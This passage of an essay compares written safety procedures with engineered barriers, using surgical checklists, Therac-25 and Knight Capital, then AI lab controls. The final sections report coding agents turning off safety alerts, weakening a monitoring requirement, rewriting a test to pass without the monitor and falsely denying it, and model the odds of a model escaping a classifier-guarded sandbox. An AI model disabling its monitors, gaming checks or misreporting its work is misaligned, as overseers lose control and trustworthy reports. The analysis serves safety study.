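Even a very good audit supplies only some of the five parts. An auditor can improve the evidence, judge it independently and criticise the standard, but the company can still release the model unless somebody makes its release or sale depend on the result. In SUBSAFE, the office that does the audits can also stop certification. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, so that a bad result would directly cost the company sales.

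The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives auditors much less power. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could dismiss its auditor or ignore the findings. A requirement in state law, such as Illinois's, is harder to abandon when a rival pulls ahead. But a law that requires only an audit still leaves the release decision with the company.

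An audit of a release decision should cover more than the model's test results. Auditors should ask for the original passing score, every later change to it, and the names and reasons of anyone who overruled an objection. They should also read the company's contracts with customers and investors. An auditor who read Boeing's 2011 agreement with Southwest would have learned, years before the 737 MAX's first test flight, that Boeing would have to cut the price of each plane by $1 million if pilots needed simulator training.

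## Written procedures compared with engineered barriers

An organisation that cannot count on its staff to check, report and refuse could try to depend on them less. Occupational safety specialists already rank equipment above rules, but their ranking does not include failure rates. A fair test would compare a rule with a barrier that does the same job. Such tests are rare, but medicine has large studies of what happens when an organisation introduces a rule.

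### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, staff confirm basic facts aloud, such as the patient's identity, any allergies, and whether the sponge count is complete. The checklist is a purely procedural safeguard, because nothing stops a surgeon who skips it from operating.

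Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, 3,733 before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. If the checklist caused the whole drop in deaths, it prevented about one death for every 140 patients.

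It is less clear how it might have done so. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose only from 34% to 57%. One hospital in a rich country completed all six for 94% of its patients both before and after, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better performance of those six steps can't explain that drop. The team introductions and briefings, which nobody could measure, might explain it, and so might the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know somebody is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but the hospitals knew about the study either way.

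### A checklist in a whole province

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced, covering more than 215,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

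| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Pilot hospitals, each with a local project leader and the support of its management | Nearly every hospital in the province that performs surgery |
| Help with the checklist | Training by a local team, plus a video, a conference call and a visit from the researchers | Usually some education, but no compulsory team training |
| Patients | Aged 16 or over, about 10% of them outpatients | All ages, about 61% of them outpatients |
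| Source of the results | Trained staff who followed each patient | Administrative records |

The checklist could still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher odds. This excludes a reduction close to the halving seen in the eight hospitals, but includes reductions large enough to matter. If the checklist caused the observed difference of six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

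Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. This is only part of the explanation, because the death rate among inpatients also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%. The administrative records may not have captured some changes in complications. The recorded rate of deep-vein clots more than doubled after hospitals introduced the checklist, and the checklist is unlikely to have caused that. Urbach and colleagues also suspect that earlier research overstated the benefit of checklists, because hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it.

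Supporters of the checklist, including people who had helped introduce it in Canada, objected in a Longwoods article that the Ontario study's methods did not support its conclusions and that patients might suffer as a result. But both studies share a basic weakness, because they compare results before and after the checklist was introduced without a group of hospitals that did not use it over the same period.

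Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used a stronger design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. In their stepped-wedge trial, groups started using the checklist on different dates in random order, so its effect could be separated from general improvement over time. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) reports that complications at the trial's two Norwegian hospitals fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant. González Mariño's *Safety of surgery* (2024) reviewed three meta-analyses that all linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but rated overall confidence in their results critically low. The meta-analyses also relied mostly on observational studies.

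The checklist probably reduces complications when teams adopt it with training and support, but it is much less certain that a ministry can get the same benefit by requiring it.

### Recorded use and actual use

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from the summer of 2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial published alongside the study. The Hospitalist summarised his editorial in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A video study in Denmark shows how a hospital can report nearly perfect use without doing much of the checking.

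Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, video-recorded 45 operations in one operating room that used a local 28-item version of the checklist. A nurse ticked off the items on a computer. The patients' records showed that staff had completed 89% of the items, but the video showed 47%, or about 13 of the 28. The team always held the first two pauses, so checking only whether those pauses took place would have given a figure of 100%. The pause before the first cut had eight items and typically lasted about 40 seconds.

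Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked others silently. However, everyone had agreed to be recorded, and people probably take more care than usual when they know a camera is running. The study also covered only one operating room, but the gap exists outside Denmark too. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent observers into ten hospitals after a survey suggested that checklist use was inconsistent, although hospitals in the state had reported it as standard practice.

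Incomplete use could therefore explain much of the weak result in Ontario. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations and deaths fell only among those patients. That comparison probably overstates the harm of skipping the checklist, because a team racing to save a dying patient is likely to skip it.

A hospital could try to enforce the checklist with software that keeps the instruments locked until the nurse has ticked every box. This would ensure that every box was ticked, which was already nearly the case in Denmark, but the nurse could still tick a box without doing the check. An engineered barrier works better when the equipment can detect the dangerous condition directly.

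### What the Therac-25 lost

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it struck the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. The Therac-25's designers left out some of this hardware and relied on software instead.

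In March 1986 an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, corrected the letter and carried on. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed a correction made during that time. The screen showed the corrected treatment, but the machine was in a dangerous mixture of the two settings. It stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which meant nothing to her, and she pressed the single key needed to continue. The patient received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180.

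In Reason's terms, the operator made a slip and corrected it. Operators also pressed the key routinely, because these machines stopped often and harmlessly; staff at one clinic counted about 40 faults on some days. The hospital had an intercom and a camera for monitoring the patient, but that day the intercom was broken and the camera unplugged. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, so the hospital put the machine back into use. A second patient received a fatal overdose there three weeks after the first.

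The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. When students at a teaching hospital typed in odd combinations of settings, its protective circuits blew fuses and blocked the beam. This is about as close as the record comes to a fair comparison, since the two machines were related and shared the fault, but only the Therac-20 still had the protective hardware. For years the error had been a nuisance on the older machine, and nobody had known that the hardware was preventing harm.

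Both the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 had engineered barriers, so comparing them doesn't test a barrier against a written rule. The Therac-25's software checks failed because the same program controlled the beam and checked it, so one error could make both fail. The Therac-20's circuits helped because they did not rely on that program.

The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out software design errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. After the accidents in Texas, the company told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the switch beneath it. The US Food and Drug Administration rejected this as inadequate. The eventual repairs included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

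### One server out of eight

In other cases, nobody had installed a barrier. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the events in a 2013 order.

Knight was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003. That function was still on the eighth server, and it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough, because engineers had moved its counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

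When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than four million orders, or about 1,500 a second. Staff then made the problem worse, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers as well.

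The mistake was ordinary, and several things could have caught it. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the trading.

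The SEC observed that a written procedure for a simple double check could have prevented the loss. A program that compared the code on all eight servers would do the same job without the risk that a technician is tired or assumes a colleague has looked. A working limit on the account would have been better still. Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so at its average rate it passed $2 million in less than a second. A second technician can catch only the error they are looking for, but the limit would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, which partly answers Perrow's worry about unforeseen combinations of failures.

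### The people behind the barrier

Automatic limits also depend on people. Someone has to set each limit, connect it, keep it connected when the software changes, and decide when a busy day justifies raising it. Designers, installers and maintenance staff need the same discipline as operators, and their errors can stay hidden longer. The dead cameras at the Y-12 uranium plant and the open connection in Irregular's tests were failures of this kind.

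Moving the discipline from operators to designers can still be worthwhile. Suppose that staff perform 1,000 hazardous operations a year and have a one in 1,000 chance of forgetting a rule each time. The chance of at least one failure in the year is about 63%. Suppose instead that a barrier replaces the rule, with a one in 1,000 chance that its designers made it useless. The average number of failures is still one a year, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, the barrier makes a catastrophe that year more than 600 times less likely. If each failure does a little harm and staff would notice and stop, the barrier's advantage shrinks.

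A useless barrier is also easier to discover, since a single test exposes it, whereas by the 3/n rule it would take about 3,000 trials to show that staff forget less than once in 1,000. But some flaws appear only in rare conditions. The error in Texas occurred only when the operator made a correction within eight seconds, and the different error that caused the last Therac-25 overdose could occur only on every 256th pass through part of the program.

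*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the equipment and taking over when it fails. People do both badly, because even a motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and skills fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need operators to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

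She also pointed out that managers may make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The Danish nurses' ticks look like a modern example of this.

Bainbridge drew on psychological experiments and experience in process industries. She did not count failures with and without automation, so her argument shows that automation makes the remaining human work harder, but not that it does more harm than good. The argument applies mainly to automatic systems whose failure leaves a person to take over at once, such as an autopilot. It applies less to a fuse on a radiation machine, because when the fuse blows, the treatment stops and nobody has to rescue the patient.

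*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of software in military accidents, extends the argument to the people who buy and build the equipment. It criticises normal accident theory and high-reliability research for examining systems only after armed forces have begun using them. Armed forces usually specify software first, have a contractor build it, and hear from its users only near the end, when changes are expensive. The study cites an estimate, for military aviation only, that 70 to 90% of decisions relevant to safety are made in the earliest design stage, though this is not the share of accidents that originate there.

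One of its examples is a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991, when 28 American soldiers died. The battery's clock became less accurate the longer it ran. According to a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office, the battery had been on for about 100 hours and its clock was off by a third of a second. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for that long without restarting it. Days before the attack, the Patriot's managers had warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

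Until the correction arrived, the safeguard was a procedure, which was useless because it told soldiers to avoid a condition they had no way to recognise. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to the distance between users and programmers, and this case supports that explanation well. The wider theory rests on four cases, three of them accidents, so it has the same selection problem as most work in this field. Its practical advice to involve users early and keep revising the software is modest and sensible. For an AI developer, that would mean asking the engineers who run tests to help design the barriers around those tests.

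### Automatic blocking at Anthropic

After its incidents became known in July 2026, Anthropic added an automatic barrier. A classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, checks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. If the classifier flags an action, the system blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, by contrast, staff still decide whether to pause.

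The difference matters because agents act so quickly. But unlike a fuse, the classifier estimates whether behaviour is suspicious, so it will sometimes be wrong. And unlike the hardware on a radiation machine, it has to contain something that may search for a gap.

Ending the task turns out to be at least as important as blocking the action. Suppose that the classifier misses one attempt in ten, and that an attempt it misses has a one in 100 chance of finding a real gap. If the system only blocked flagged actions and let the model carry on, a model that made 500 attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting out. If the first flagged attempt ends the run, the model has to succeed before the classifier catches it once, and the chance falls to about 0.11%:

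0.001 / (1 − 0.099) ≈ 0.0011

Here 0.001 is the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed and succeeds, and 0.099 is the chance that it goes unnoticed and fails, leaving the model free to try again. Over 1,000 such runs, the chance of at least one escape is still about 67%. The barrier greatly reduces the risk in each run, but a developer that performs hundreds of thousands of runs also needs sound isolation behind it.

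These calculations assume that the classifier misses attempts at random. Training could make this assumption false, because a model that scores well whenever the classifier misses an attempt may learn which kinds of behaviour it misses. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in reinforcement learning to avoid rewarding evasion. Some high-risk training environments remained paused in August because they needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

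The search for gaps can also help defenders. Anthropic has its unreleased models try to break out under supervision so that staff can repair the gaps they find. When it searched the records of recent internal tests, it found no case in which a model had broken through its isolation software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used several mistakes people made in configuring the software, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

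### When the operator is an AI agent

Engineered barriers need maintenance, and AI companies increasingly give that work to agents. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases from earlier that month in which agents doing routine coding had weakened the systems that monitor them. Neither agent was attacking anything, and *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

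In the 3 October case, a researcher told an agent not to post messages in the company's chat system while it collected material there. The monitoring system later stalled. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) recounts that the agent decided the instruction did not cover safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them.

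On 6 October another agent was copying a feature from existing code. A different agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the work, it weakened that requirement, and both it and the agent it delegated to then read the weaker wording as permission to leave the monitor out. They also changed the test that confirmed the monitor was present into one that confirmed it was absent. When asked directly, the agent told the user it had not removed the monitor, a statement OpenAI calls false.

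Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither reached the highest severity level, so nothing stopped the work automatically.

People misread instructions in the same way. The soldiers at Dhahran had a vague warning, and Boeing's staff took advantage of vague categories. But an agent that reads an instruction too broadly can act on it faster and on a larger scale than a technician can, and the agents working with it may be copies of the same model. A second agent did little good in these cases. In the first, it objected but then obeyed its superior, as the engineers at Thiokol did, and in the second it shared the misreading. Two agents that run on the same model and pass each other their conclusions belong near complete dependence on Swain and Guttmann's scale until measurements show otherwise.

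It is hard to say whether these were mistakes or violations. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task without meaning harm. The company has not ruled out a specific tendency to evade monitoring, and it said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is some evidence against the benign explanation. Two cases and an unknown number of uneventful tasks cannot settle the question, so OpenAI plans to test the models in paired situations and rerun them from the same starting points.

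The disclosure also revealed a gap in monitoring that does not depend on motive. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, so OpenAI was monitoring the agents but not the software they had launched.

The first of OpenAI's two remedies is closer to a rule than a barrier. The company requires an automatic reviewer for all internal coding by agents, and it has updated the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer was already instructed to block attempts to get around security measures, and its instructions are now more specific. But it is still a software operator following instructions, and like other such operators, it could misinterpret them. The second remedy is closer to a barrier. OpenAI plans to define what monitoring each kind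 of work needs and to automatically end any work that falls short, which would not require an agent to understand why monitoring matters.

A stricter version would deny every working agent permission to change the monitor's settings, just as the Air Force eventually kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles outside the launch centres. An agent that misunderstood an instruction or wanted to escape notice would then be unable to change them. The remaining risk would come from the people or other agents who have that permission.

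In the October case, the monitor stalled because it could not save its findings, which held up the researcher's work. It is usually safer for a barrier to stop work when something is wrong, but this gives whoever is waiting a reason to bypass it. A company that prevents its agents from turning off a monitor therefore needs someone on call who can repair it within minutes and has no stake in the delayed work.
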